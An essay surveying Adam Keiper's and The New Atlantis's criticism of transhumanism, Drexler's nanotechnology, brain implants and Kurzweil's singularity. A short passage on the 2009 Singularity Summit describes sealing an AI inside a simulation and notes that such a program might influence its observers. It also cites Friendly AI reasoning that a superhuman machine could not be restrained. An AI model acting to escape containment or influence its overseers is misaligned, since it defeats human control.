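# Adam Keiper's New Atlantis criticism of transhumanism and the singularity

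## Who is Adam Keiper, and what was The New Atlantis for?

Adam Keiper is an American editor who writes on science and politics. In 2003 he helped found *The New Atlantis*, a Washington quarterly about technology and society, and he later edited it for about ten years. During that time he and a few colleagues, chiefly the political scientist Charles T. Rubin and the writer Ari N. Schulman, criticized at length people who expected and wanted technology to remake the human race. They published this criticism in the magazine and, from autumn 2009, on its blog Futurisms. Their targets included hopes for tiny machines and brain implants, the forecasts of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and plans to make a superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) safe by giving it good intentions.

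Transhumanism is a movement to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing and death. Its supporters range from people who want longer, healthier lives to people who hope to move their minds into computers. They think human nature can be improved like anything else.

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a function goes to infinity. Kurzweil made the idea famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that technological change keeps accelerating, so people who forecast from past experience will predict dates that are too late.

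Friendly AI is a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, for advanced AI built with the goal of acting well toward people. The reasoning is that nobody could reliably restrain a machine much smarter than the people controlling it, so its makers would have to get its goals right from the start.

### The editor and the magazine

Keiper came to these subjects from politics. He has a political science degree from American University and has written mostly about space exploration, nanotechnology and brain implants, according to *Adam Keiper*, a biography on the website of Tikvah, a Jewish educational organisation. Another founder, Eric Cohen, edited the new magazine in 2003 and also directed a project on biotechnology and democracy at the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), according to the author's note to his *Bioethics in Wartime* (2003). Keiper was writing for the magazine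 by its second issue and took over as editor around 2007.

Keiper gave up the editorship in 2017 but stayed on as a senior editor. *The New Atlantis*' *A Note to Our Readers* (5 September 2017) announced that Schulman would succeed him and that Keiper would move to the books and arts section of the *Weekly Standard*, a conservative magazine that closed in December 2018. He is now executive editor of *The Bulwark*, a political news and opinion site, according to his Bluesky profile. He testified before Congress on automation and jobs in 2016 but does not appear to have written on AI since he stepped down as editor, so his case against the transhumanists predates large language models. Schulman still edits *The New Atlantis* and, unlike Keiper, has a background in computing. According to the Gibbons Institute's *Ari Schulman*, he has a degree in computer science and once worked at Cycorp, which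 tries to give computers common sense by writing out human knowledge in formal logic.

EPPC, which founded the magazine, is a conservative think tank that aims to apply Jewish and Christian tradition to law, culture and politics. It was still the publisher in January 2010. The masthead of The New Atlantis (2011) shows that by May 2011 a separate non-profit, the Center for the Study of Technology and Society, had taken over in partnership with EPPC. The Center is the publisher today. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, the Center's donors include the John Templeton Foundation, which gave $252,920 in 2016, and two conservative funders, the Sarah Scaife and Bradley foundations, which gave smaller sums in 2020.

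The magazine's editors review what it prints but do not send essays to outside referees. This caused the most trouble in 2016, when Keiper published a 143-page survey of research on sexuality and gender, and members of the Johns Hopkins faculty objected that it misdescribed the science. The lack of peer review matters less for the essays on transhumanism, since most of them argue about what people ought to want. But where they make technical claims, readers have only the author's own research to rely on.

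Cohen and Keiper started the magazine during a national quarrel over the ethics of biology. Scottish scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep a few years before, and George W. Bush's administration was fighting with Congress and much of the scientific world over research that destroys human embryos. Yuval Levin (2018), in *What Happened to Bioethics?*, recalled that the ethics of biology was a prominent and bitterly contested political question in those years, and his title suggests how far it had faded since. In 2003 Levin was a senior editor of the magazine and also worked for the President's Council on Bioethics, the advisory body Bush had set up under the physician and philosopher Leon Kass. Kass wrote for the first issue, arguing against the pursuit of "ageless bodies" and "happy souls".

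### Mastering nature, and then mastering man

The journal's name comes from *New Atlantis* (1627), a fable by Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who did much to found modern science. It describes an island whose people live with advanced science and technology. The editors write on the masthead of The New Atlantis (2020) that the fable offers no obvious answers and perhaps seduces more than it warns, but that it hints at the problem of letting science flourish without allowing it to destroy or dehumanise us.

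Bacon wanted knowledge to serve the "relief of man's estate", by which he meant less suffering, better health and a richer life. Levin (2006) concluded that modern science had been a moral enterprise from the start, not a neutral search for facts. The magazine's writers mostly approved of that enterprise, and argued for nuclear power, sending people to Mars and genetically modified crops. They objected to extending the mastery of nature to human beings, whom it was meant to serve.

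*Humanism and Transhumanism*, an essay in The New Atlantis by the political scientist Fred Baumann, gives the fullest account of why that extension should matter. Baumann defines humanism as looking at the world from the point of view and in the interests of human beings. A humanist science changes the world to suit them. Once science can change people as well, they become raw material like everything else, and the question "Why not be the best we can be?" no longer has its old answer. That answer was that "best" has a limit, because the best human being is still human. Without that limit, "best" can only mean best at getting what we want, and what we want comes partly from restless desire and partly from what other people push us into wanting.

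This also undercuts the usual argument against utopias, as Baumann admits. Critics of Marx could say that his plan would fail because it did not fit human nature. The behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose novel *Walden Two* (1948) describes a community made perfectly content by conditioning, met much the same objection. But if engineers can change human nature, a plan's conflict with it is no longer a reason to expect failure, and a critic has to show that success would be bad.

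Baumann's argument rests on what he calls inwardness, the inner life that grows out of reflecting on oneself. In his account, a self forms over the years as a person meets difficulties, overcomes some, fails at others, and tries to make sense of the result. Baumann holds that this requires things one cannot wish away, above all a vulnerable and mortal body. If the body and its moods became consumer options, "ordered up like a car from a dealer", he thinks a person's relation to his own self would weaken. Baumann quotes Kurzweil's nearly opposite view, that what makes us human is our ability to reach beyond our limitations.

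A life without any resistance would plausibly be shallow, but it is hard to see why the resistance has to come from arthritis or from death at eighty. Baumann grants that solving one problem produces new ones, and a person who lived for three hundred years would presumably still face rivals, failures and griefs. So the argument works best against the far end of the transhumanist programme, where control is nearly total and virtual worlds can satisfy every wish, and is fairly weak against any single step towards it.

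Baumann answers that the danger lies in the steps themselves. Each brings health or convenience, and anyone who defends one by saying that a man with a hearing aid is already a cyborg has adopted the transhumanist position while defending a humane device. Baumann also argues that individuals would not really choose, because once some people had enhanced themselves, the rest would have to keep up or fall behind, as athletes do where steroids are common. Baumann aimed this at libertarians who support enhancement in the name of freedom, and added that a world with hostile AI or runaway self-copying machines would probably need a very powerful and intrusive government to guard against them. I would call the point about competition the strongest in the essay if it did not overlook that vaccination and literacy spread partly through the same pressure, and few people regret them. Pressure shows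 that a choice is not free, but it takes a separate argument to show that the thing chosen is bad.

### The "extinctionist project"

Rubin used the term "extinctionist project", which Keiper adopted, for the aim of remaking human nature until something else replaces it. The first issue of The New Atlantis (2003) carried Rubin's essay "Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature", which the table of contents describes as being about "the project to make human beings extinct". He returned to the theme in 2006 with "The Rhetoric of Extinction", a review of four books on transhumanism. In a summary line under the review, the magazine writes that transhumanists find humanity inadequate and "have given up on it". Its book series published Rubin's *Eclipse of Man* in 2014.

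Humanity could go extinct in this sense without a catastrophe, if each generation accepted the improvements on offer until its descendants had nothing important in common with us. A transhumanist can fairly object that a species that chooses to become something it prefers has not suffered what the dodo suffered, and that the word "extinction" sounds horrifying because we associate it with cases like the dodo's. Rubin's label is close to a plain description of what the roboticist Hans Moravec had in mind when he wrote cheerfully of machines as the heirs of mankind. Applied to somebody who wants to live to 120 in good health, the label is a prediction about where that wish leads, and whether it is right depends on Baumann's point about small steps.

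The 2006 review appeared in an issue whose lead essays, grouped under the heading "Man, Mind, and Machines", also included Keiper on brain implants and Mark Halpern on the Turing test. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer. Turing proposed that if the judge cannot tell which is which, we may as well credit the computer with thinking. The contents page of The New Atlantis (2006) gives Halpern's subject as "the fallacy of thinking computers".

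Halpern argued that computers cannot think, while Rubin asked whether we should want to be replaced. If Halpern is right, the successors Rubin feared will have no minds, and the danger is that people will hand the world over to them anyway. If Halpern is wrong, Rubin's objection still stands. Much of what the magazine printed on these subjects combines doubts about whether a thing is possible with doubts about whether it is desirable, and evidence against one kind of doubt does not answer the other.

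The editors' position was always clear, but *The New Atlantis* also published people who disagreed with it. In the second issue, the political scientist Larry Arnhart argued that biotechnology would not change our bodies, brains and desires. If he was right, most of the alarm was unnecessary. The summer 2011 issue included "The Case for Enhancing People" by Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, and an essay by Benjamin Storey, "Liberation Biology, Lost in the Cosmos", whose title plays on that of a book by Bailey. In 2006 Benjamin Hippen argued for a market in kidneys, and Peter Augustine Lawler answered him. Later issues carried letters about Halpern's essay and about "the enhancement wars".

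### Was it politics under the name of bioethics?

Transhumanists disliked the magazine; the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation, called it a rallying point for neo-Luddites. A more serious attack came from within academic bioethics. Ruth Macklin's *The New Conservatives in Bioethics* (2006), in the *Hastings Center Report*, a leading journal of the field, described a new political movement whose method was "mean-spirited, mystical, and emotional" and which claimed insight into ultimate truth while disavowing reason. Letícia Erig Osório de Azambuja (2006), summarising the article for Brazilian readers in *Atualização científica*, wrote that Macklin saw *The New Atlantis* as an attempt to launch that movement inside bioethics. Macklin also thought the labels "conservative" and "liberal" useless. Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center, would count as a conservative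 for his criticism of embryo research and as a liberal for supporting universal health care and free choice on abortion. Callahan had written for *The New Atlantis* months earlier, and in the same issue of the *Report* he too objected to mixing bioethics with party politics.

Cohen also had an article in that issue. In *Conservative Bioethics and the Search for Wisdom* (2006), he accepted the label "conservative", with reservations, but denied that the position was only religious. He granted that most people who held it were believers, but argued that the idea of human dignity behind it required no particular faith. He himself hoped that God existed but was far from certain. He described calling an argument "religious" to avoid answering it as a "secular form of philosophical laziness". He also defended Kass's council as unusually mixed in its views. He wrote that at least nine of its eighteen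 members publicly supported some research that destroys embryos, while the commission that advised President Clinton had no moral opponent of such research.

Macklin was right about the magazine's politics, but its writers had openly acknowledged them. In the first issue, Levin (2003) called bioethics "a key conservative priority". A few months later, in *Why Conservatives Care About Biotechnology*, Adam Wolfson conceded some truth in the charge that the embryo debate was partly a proxy for the fight over abortion. Keiper, writing in *National Review*, described the magazine's outlook as "particularly American and conservative". The phrase "disavows reason" is hard to reconcile with Cohen's article or Baumann's, whatever one thinks of their conclusions.

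Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his co-author Sam Berger made a stranger argument in 2007. They traced what they called the neoconservative critique of biotechnology to Karl Marx and the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, citing essays from *The New Atlantis* by Cohen and Paul J. Cella III. They argued that the worry about technology turning bodies into commodities came from Marx and the worry about mastery from Heidegger. In their view, conservatives had inherited a suspicion of technology as such and could not tell bad technologies from good ones. Moreno repeated the argument in a book, and the review in Reason (2012) described it as the book's best part. But in *The Clone Wars*, Moreno (2007) also judged neoconservative writers on bioethics "vastly more coherent and comprehensive" than progressives, and summed up their message in one word, hubris.

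Brendan Foht (2012), later the magazine's associate editor, replied in *Bioethics Without Ethics* that Moreno had misread several of its contributors. He argued that the historical case was weak. The only reference to Heidegger by a conservative scholar that Moreno and Berger had produced was an epigraph in a book by Francis Fukuyama, and Hans Jonas, the pupil of Heidegger who influenced Kass, had broken with his teacher over ethics. Foht also argued that conservatives did have a criterion, since they opposed research that destroyed human embryos and encouraged stem cell research that did not.

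Foht wins the exchange about Heidegger fairly easily. However, his criterion settles the stem cell question and hardly any of the others, because brain implants and thinking machines don't destroy embryos. For those cases Foht had a broader distinction, between mastering nature and mastering human nature, but it is not obvious which side of it an electrode that stops a tremor falls on.

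## What did Keiper conclude about nanotechnology and brain implants?

Keiper thought that machines able to build almost anything atom by atom might be possible and deserved an official test. He also thought that academics had founded a discipline to worry about them much too early, and that brain implants were already helping sick people. He made these arguments in three long essays for *The New Atlantis*, published in 2003, 2006 and 2007. He grew less patient with the enthusiasts over those years, though he never claimed to have proved them wrong.

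### Two technologies with one name

Nanotechnology works at the scale of the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), Keiper complained that scientists used "nanotechnology" for two very different things.

Mainstream nanotechnology means making nanoscale particles and materials and finding uses for them. Some substances gain useful properties when ground that finely, and by 2003 manufacturers had put nanoparticles in sunscreens, paints, tennis equipment and stain-resistant clothing. Keiper considered this a promising branch of materials science but little more.

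Molecular manufacturing is a proposal by the American engineer Eric Drexler to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Keiper compared mainstream nanotechnology to better eyeshadow and Drexler's version to a whole new face. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described an "assembler" that could "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement". One assembler could never make anything big enough to use, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If each made one copy per generation, a single assembler would become about a billion after thirty generations. Drexler imagined pumping them into a vat with fuel and raw materials to grow a rocket engine in less than a day.

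The shared name mattered because federal funding was at stake. Congress initially gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, $422 million, and spending rose every year. An early 2004 article in The New Atlantis argued that politicians voted for these sums because they believed in Drexler's version of nanotechnology. One congressman spoke of moving to "an age of self-replication". But the money went to the makers of better materials, whose trade association, the NanoBusiness Alliance, treated Drexler as a crank. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2008), in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution*, found the same talk of "revolution" in government reports and in the most speculative writing. He argued that if those promising a revolution meant it, the public should vote on it first.

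### The case for testing Drexler's idea

Keiper wrote that nobody had yet made a "rock-solid argument" against Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing, and he suspected that many of the scientists who sneered at it did not know what they were talking about.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for work on carbon molecules. Smalley told Congress in 1999 that Drexler's nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy". In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to hold atoms, but fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He also pointed out that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins, so if atomically precise building were impossible, life would be too. Keiper called this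 answer "devastating".

Drexler's ribosome example was less devastating than he thought. A ribosome proves that a molecular machine can build something, but it builds only chains of amino acids, and it needs water. Smalley pressed this point when the two men debated in print in December 2003. He said that such chemistry could not make steel or a silicon crystal, and asked what other kind Drexler had in mind. Drexler answered that his machines would position molecules mechanically and would not copy biology. The 2004 article in The New Atlantis judged that the exchange "did not settle the matter", which seems right.

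Keiper acknowledged a large gap in Drexler's plan, since nobody knew how to make an assembler. He wanted the government to find out how. Congress was then considering "grand challenges" for nanotechnology, modelled on Kennedy's Moon programme, and Keiper proposed making the first assembler one of them. A nanoscale computer or robotic arm could be an intermediate goal, as the Mercury and Gemini flights had been for Apollo.

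One version of Congress's 2003 nanotechnology bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final version ordered a study only of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. Chemists had already achieved this. According to the same article in The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study.

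*Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* (2005), an editorial signed by the magazine's editors, urged the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to analyze clearly what molecular manufacturing could do and say whether it deserved federal money. Keiper sent the editorial to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, according to the institute's *New Atlantis calls for NAS analysis of molecular manufacturing*. In its report, released in late 2006, the Council observed that the work so far consisted mainly of "abstract models" and called for experiments. This was sensible advice, but the editors had hoped for a yes or no.

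As of December 2026, nobody appears to have built an assembler, a machine that can build almost anything and copy itself. Chemists have made molecular motors and other moving parts, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for it in 2016, but these are a long way from an assembler. Some of the forecasts that Keiper collected in 2003 have already failed, including an all-purpose nanotech entertainment system around 2020. Robert Freitas, the leading theorist of medical nanomachines, told one interviewer that they were "at least 10 to 20 years away" and another that they would take 40 years, so his prediction could still come true. None of this proves Drexler wrong, especially as so few people have tried to build an assembler, but it does make Keiper's confidence in 2003 look too high.

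### Gray goo

Self-copying machines also inspired the most famous fear about nanotechnology. Drexler warned in 1986 that escaped assemblers might devour all life on Earth, an outcome he called "gray goo". By 1990 he thought such an accident very unlikely, because an assembler designed for a vat of special fluid could no more run outdoors than a car could run on tree sap.

Keiper answered that a terrorist or an enemy state might design a self-copying machine that was not helpless. He cited Freitas's calculation that such machines could in theory destroy the biosphere in under three hours, but would give off so much heat that the authorities would notice at once. Machines slow enough to give off almost no detectable heat would need about twenty months, which would leave time to organise a defence. Keiper found narrower weapons more plausible, such as machines that ate road tar and tyre rubber,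 or that attacked a single group of people.

The computer scientist Bill Joy argued in *Wired* in 2000 that researchers should give up nanotechnology research, under international treaties with inspections. Keiper doubted that anyone could enforce such a ban, because nanotechnology needs no giant equipment or huge budgets and a small laboratory could pass its work off as ordinary chemistry. Drexler feared that a ban would take "detailed, universal policing on a totalitarian scale", and Keiper thought that only such policing, or a terrible disaster, could make a ban work.

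This is a good argument against Joy, but it fits badly with the rest of the essay. Keiper wanted a national project to build the machine whose misuse he thought nobody could reliably prevent. He could have argued that it was better for America to build it first, as people had argued about the atomic bomb, but he did not.

According to King, Whitaker and Jones in *Speculative Ethics*, Drexler later accepted that nanoscale manufacturing does not need self-copying devices. This avoids part of the problem, because governments could ban those devices and keep the factories. King and colleagues also think gray goo probably distracted ethicists from more useful questions.

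### Was nanoethics premature?

Keiper was noticeably more sceptical of Drexler's nanotechnology by the time he wrote *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007). He described Drexler's followers as a tiny group modelling devices that "do not now, and might not ever, exist", and called the Foresight Institute "badly adrift". He gave no new technical objection, and seems to have changed his view because four more years had passed without an assembler or even much experimental work.

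Some academics hoped to found a field called nanoethics, modelled partly on bioethics, to study the ethics of nanotechnology. Keiper thought the comparison with bioethics showed why they should wait. When bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, doctors had long practised medicine and biotechnology had been advancing for decades, so bioethicists could apply old methods of ethics to problems that people already had. Nanoethicists had mostly speculation to work with, apart from the fairly ordinary question of whether nanoparticles were safe, which Keiper agreed needed research.

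He described a "chain of uncertainties" between a forecast and the future. An imaginable technology may be impossible. If it is possible, it may still never be developed. If it is developed, it may not turn out as people expected, and even if it roughly does, it will have unintended consequences.

Some invented numbers show how these doubts multiply. If an imagined machine has a 50% chance of being possible, a 40% chance of being built if it is possible, and a 30% chance of changing the world roughly as forecast if it is built, the chance that the forecast comes true is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. If only one such machine in ten has no important side effects, the forecaster's complete picture has a 0.6% chance of being right. (Keiper would have said none, since he thought side effects were certain.) But the same numbers give a 20% chance that somebody builds the machine in some form. These doubts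 are therefore a much better argument against detailed plans for one particular future than against thinking about the future at all.

Keiper also saw problems of facts, politics and values in what nanoethicists wrote. On facts, he accused them of moving from current laboratory science to futurists' wildest hopes as if the second followed from the first. On politics, he said they called for a "global dialogue", or for arms control over weapons that did not exist, without explaining who would bring it about. Rubin had already raised the problem of values, which was that nanoethicists took values as given, either by surveying what people approved of or by borrowing a popular aim such as sustainable development, instead of asking which human goods most deserved protection.

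Several people Keiper had criticised wrote to The New Atlantis in reply. Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts, who study the history of nanotechnology, said that nanoethics was overdue, because the microchip industry was about to count as nanotechnology and had polluted parts of California for decades without ethicists examining it. Patrick Lin, who ran the small Nanoethics Group, argued that ethicists never start at exactly the right time and that early is better than late. He pointed out that governments plan for terrorist attacks without knowing what form the next one will take.

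Keiper was not persuaded, and jokingly asked whether the world would be better if universities had employed "automobile ethicists" in 1900, with a journal called *CarEthics*. The history of the car mostly supports him. Public health experts gave an early and correct warning about leaded petrol, but only in the 1920s, when it was already on sale. Keiper also argued that premature ethics could do harm by leading to rules that blocked good uses of a technology or encouraged bad ones.

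The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made a similar case at almost the same time. He criticized a trick of grammar in which a writer begins with "if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder" and, a few steps later, treats anyone who doubts that the research will work as an accomplice to murder. The writer has dropped the "if" and is using an imaginary future to make demands on the present. Nordmann added that ethical concern is a scarce resource, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures when existing technologies need attention. He also separated what the laws of nature allow from what human beings can build, a distinction Keiper had blurred when he called Drexler's appeal to biology devastating. According to the Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics*, Nordmann also wanted an academy of sciences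 to say whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility, much as the *New Atlantis* editors had wanted in 2005.

But Nordmann criticised opponents of human enhancement as well as its supporters, and his argument applies to much of what *The New Atlantis* printed. Rubin's warnings about the "extinctionist project" concern a future at least as uncertain as Drexler's. So does the end of Keiper's 2003 essay, where he asks whether there is room for wonder "where atoms march at our command".

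The natural reply to both men is that stakes matter as well as likelihood. On the invented figures above, a 6% chance of killing a million people is as bad, on average, as the certain death of 60,000, which would clearly deserve an ethicist's time. If concern is scarce, it should go where it can prevent the most harm, which may not be the nearest problem. The weakness of this reply is that the 6% is made up. For a machine that nobody knows how to build, the true figure might be a thousand times smaller, and we couldn't tell from the calculation.

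Lin had the better general argument, because some disasters leave no time to think once they start. But Keiper's advice on nanotechnology has held up well. When King and colleagues surveyed the field some years later, they found that informed debate had come to focus on questions such as whether nanomaterials are toxic, which is where Keiper had said the real work lay.

### What could brain implants do?

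In *The Age of Neuroelectronics* (2006), Keiper turned to technology that links brains or nerves with electronic devices. Much of the essay is history, which he used to show that few of the developments in the news were new.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the skull. Each wavy line combines the signals of many neurons doing different things, though journalists liked to describe EEG as mind-reading. Keiper compared the researcher to someone standing outside a neighbour's closed window during a loud party where the guests speak a foreign language. The listener can tell whether the guests are cheerful or angry, but not what they are saying. Even so, in the late 1980s two researchers used EEG to build a system that let people spell 2.3 characters a minute by watching letters flash on a screen.

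Keiper judged the remote-controlled rats of 2002 "barely an advancement". Scientists in New York had announced that they could steer rats by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and newspapers widely covered the "robo-rats". But James Olds had discovered in 1953 that he could send a rat to almost any spot in a box by giving its brain a small shock whenever it stepped the right way. Keiper's judgement is fair about the principle, though Olds did not steer rats across open fields.

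Keiper did think that deep brain stimulation "really works", though he wrote that nobody knew how. Surgeons place an electrode deep in the brain, and a device in the chest sends pulses to it. More than 30,000 people with Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders had received the implants, and most had apparently done well. The implants could also change moods. A neurosurgeon had told the President's Council on Bioethics about a Belgian patient whose electrode had four contacts. She preferred the second for ordinary days at home and the fourth for parties, because it made her livelier and more articulate.

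Keiper did not think stories like this show that a person is a complicated machine with adjustable settings. He wrote that we are "neither machines nor ghosts" but "psychophysical unities", and that a device can work with the brain without the brain being a device. That is true, but it only rebuts one bad argument, and he offered little evidence for his own view. Some of his best material is awkward for that view. In the 1960s the Yale scientist José Delgado made a man turn his head from side to side by stimulating his brain, and each time the man gave a reason of his own, such as that he was looking for his slippers. Keiper called results like this creepy but didn't explain, as he needed to, how they fit with his view of what we are.

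### Speech and limbs since 2006

The most advanced implant for controlling machines was BrainGate, a chip with 96 electrodes. Its first user, a paralysed man named Matthew Nagle, could move a cursor, change the volume on a television, and open and close a simple robotic hand. Keiper admired this but thought such implants made sense for "almost no one" yet, because they were risky, expensive, inaccurate and tiring. He expected them to improve and help people who could not speak.

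Brain implants have improved greatly. Casey Harrell, who is almost completely paralysed by ALS, now speaks through an implant in a version of his own voice, Carly Cassella reported in *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice* (2026). He received it in a BrainGate trial and can talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, Davis described a system that turns brain signals into sound within ten milliseconds. A reanalysis of their recordings made 94% of the words intelligible, and a former singer with ALS managed a musical scale. But outside experts still wanted real-time tests and devices that fit entirely inside the body, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the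 voice to speak and sing* (2026). In September, the company Paradromics (2026) had announced that a woman with a fully implanted device had used it to chat with her grandchildren by phone.

Keiper was more doubtful about limbs. A human arm can move in seven independent ways and a hand in twenty-two, and he thought there was "just too much information required for dexterous control" by any descendant of the implants he had seen. He was too pessimistic about the arm. In 2012 BrainGate researchers reported that a paralysed woman had used a robotic arm to pick up a bottle of coffee and drink from it. Soon afterwards a team in Pittsburgh gave another woman control of seven kinds of movement, six for moving and turning the robotic hand and one for its grip, but these did not include most of what fingers do.

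More people with paralysis are now trying robotic arms, according to Daniel Moran's *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials* (2026). The most impressive recent work on gesture, which NIH described in *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026), decodes speech and upper-body movements together, but it moves a figure on a screen rather than a robotic arm. So Keiper's doubt still seems right for the hand, though perhaps not for the reason he gave. Speech also takes very fine control of many muscles, yet a few hundred electrodes and good software have captured enough of it. Keiper partly anticipated this when he suggested that a computer in an artificial hand could work out the details of a grip once the patient decided to pick up a cup.

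Keiper worried about a "middle range" of years, between crude implants for desperate patients and the uploading of minds into computers, when surgery would be safe enough and implants good enough for healthy people to want them. The crude implants never worried him much, and he thought worrying about uploading was a waste of effort. He expected commercial pressure to help bring the middle period about. American regulators had approved a nerve stimulator in 2005 as a last resort for severe depression, and its maker had reportedly hired hundreds of salespeople. Keiper wondered how long the device would remain a last resort.

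The people who speak through implants in 2026 had all lost their natural speech, so the middle range has not arrived. But Paradromics says its technology is meant to "restore and enhance human capabilities", and Keiper gave no rule for distinguishing restoration from enhancement. The Belgian patient already wanted one setting for ordinary life and another for parties, and Keiper did not say whether her doctor should have agreed.

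## What did the Futurisms blog argue against Kurzweil and the transhumanists?

Keiper's three essays were mostly about machines, but Futurisms, the blog he launched with Rubin and Schulman in October 2009, followed the transhumanist movement from week to week. They disliked the future the movement hoped for, and they particularly objected to the idea that this future would come whether or not anyone wanted it.

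First Things' *Critiquing the Project to Reengineer Humanity* (2009), a friendly notice in a religious magazine, took its title from the blog's tagline. It treated the futurists as a fringe group but quoted the bloggers' reason for bothering with them, that they "are not unconnected to the central aims of the modern scientific project". It named only Rubin and Schulman as founders, but a month later First Things' *The Future of Human Nature* (2009) listed Keiper as a writer too. Schulman did most of the conference reporting, and Keiper's clearest contributions are a comment and an email he wrote to an opponent in 2010.

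The blog seems to have been busiest in its first few years. Of the seventeen selected posts on one contributor's page at The New Atlantis, sixteen date from before March 2012 and the last is from March 2014.

### Does anybody have to build it?

The three men disagreed about whether the singularity could happen. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that Keiper found many of the transhumanists' broad predictions "basically implausible", while Schulman and Rubin thought many of them possible, at least in theory. All three agreed that the singularity was not inevitable and that choosing it would be a bad mistake. Schulman gave one practical reason during a squabble over a transhumanist's hacked website, arguing that people who cannot keep malicious software off a blog should not expect to stay in control once technology reaches into their minds.

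Schulman borrowed his argument about inevitability from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who wrote one of the first chatbots in the 1960s and later became a critic of his field. Weizenbaum called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because it relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility. An engineer who thinks superhuman machines are coming regardless can help build them without asking whether they should exist. If enough engineers reason this way, their belief helps bring the machines about.

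This explains why the belief is dangerous, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Schulman heard a better version of it that October from the journalist Gary Wolf, who told a conference panel that moral views about technological change hardly matter. Wolf said that nothing will stop a technology as long as somebody sees a benefit in it. Schulman, reporting for The New Atlantis (2009), labelled this "Determinist-Lite" and moved on. Wolf's claim deserved an answer, because it depends only on competition, not fate. Every company might prefer that nobody build a certain machine, yet each might build it for fear that a rival will.

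Keiper had made a similar argument in 2003, when he doubted that anyone could enforce Bill Joy's proposed ban on nanotechnology. Schulman reported in The New Atlantis that Kurzweil gave Joy much the same answer at the conference and added that a ban would sacrifice the benefits of these technologies. If Keiper and Kurzweil were right that a free society could not enforce such a ban, the future may depend on human choices even if nobody chose that future.

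Some cases support Schulman. For example, nobody is known to have cloned a human being in the thirty years since Dolly, though some laboratories could probably try. But the example is only mildly encouraging, because a superhuman machine might give an army or company an advantage that a cloned baby does not.

### At the Singularity Summit

Wolf's panel was part of the Singularity Summit, a two-day conference in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. According to Forbes (2009), more than 800 people attended, at $498 a ticket. Its reporter met two hedge fund managers from London who considered the singularity vital to their long-term investing. Schulman wrote in The New Atlantis that he had lunch with a British cabin maker who wanted to talk about knots in wood.

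Schulman thought David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, gave "far and away the best talk" of the first day. He praised Chalmers in The New Atlantis for going straight to the question of whether the singularity will happen. The usual argument for it is that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design one more intelligent than itself, which could do the same, and so on until human intelligence was far behind.

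The argument depends on a first machine, and Chalmers doubted that copying a human brain was the way to get one. He proposed evolving programs inside a simulated world instead, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, also named Chalmers the star of the day. "Leakproof" refers to the hope of keeping such programs harmless by sealing them inside their simulation. But people would have to observe a program for it to be useful, and it might then influence them. Schulman found Chalmers's remarks on ethics "rather suspect" but gave no reason in his summary of the day.

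Schulman was much harder on Kurzweil, who closed the first day by commenting on the other speakers and ran twenty minutes over. He compared Kurzweil in The New Atlantis to a king who comes down after the play to deliver his judgment. Their one real disagreement was about copying the brain. Kurzweil said that nobody expected to get AI just by copying a brain, and that engineers would come to understand intelligence by doing the copying. Schulman asked whether reproducing something at a very low level must reveal how it works at a higher one.

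Schulman was right to doubt that building a mind would explain it. Engineers have since built very capable AI by training artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, without copying a brain. They didn't need to understand how these systems work to build them, and they still only partly understand them.

Kurzweil devoted his second talk to his critics. Schulman agreed with him that computers had kept doing things sceptics said they never would, and that people stop being impressed by an invention once they understand it. But he asked whether the singularity would then also seem mundane once it arrived. Perhaps it would, but mundane things can still be valuable, as antibiotics are. Schulman's better complaint was that Kurzweil kept "picking really low-hanging fruit" and avoided his smartest critics.

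The audience interested Schulman as much as the talks did. During the breaks, people crowded round the famous speakers and asked one another where "Ray" was. In his closing verdict, reprinted at length in the blog post *Singularity Summit Postscript*, Schulman wrote that the proceedings "rang of celebrity worship". He praised the organisers' efficiency but thought they should have held seminars rather than a scientific conference, because the movement's members wanted to discuss what they were doing together. The blogger who reprinted his verdict drew nearly the opposite lesson and suggested something closer to a political rally or a revival meeting.

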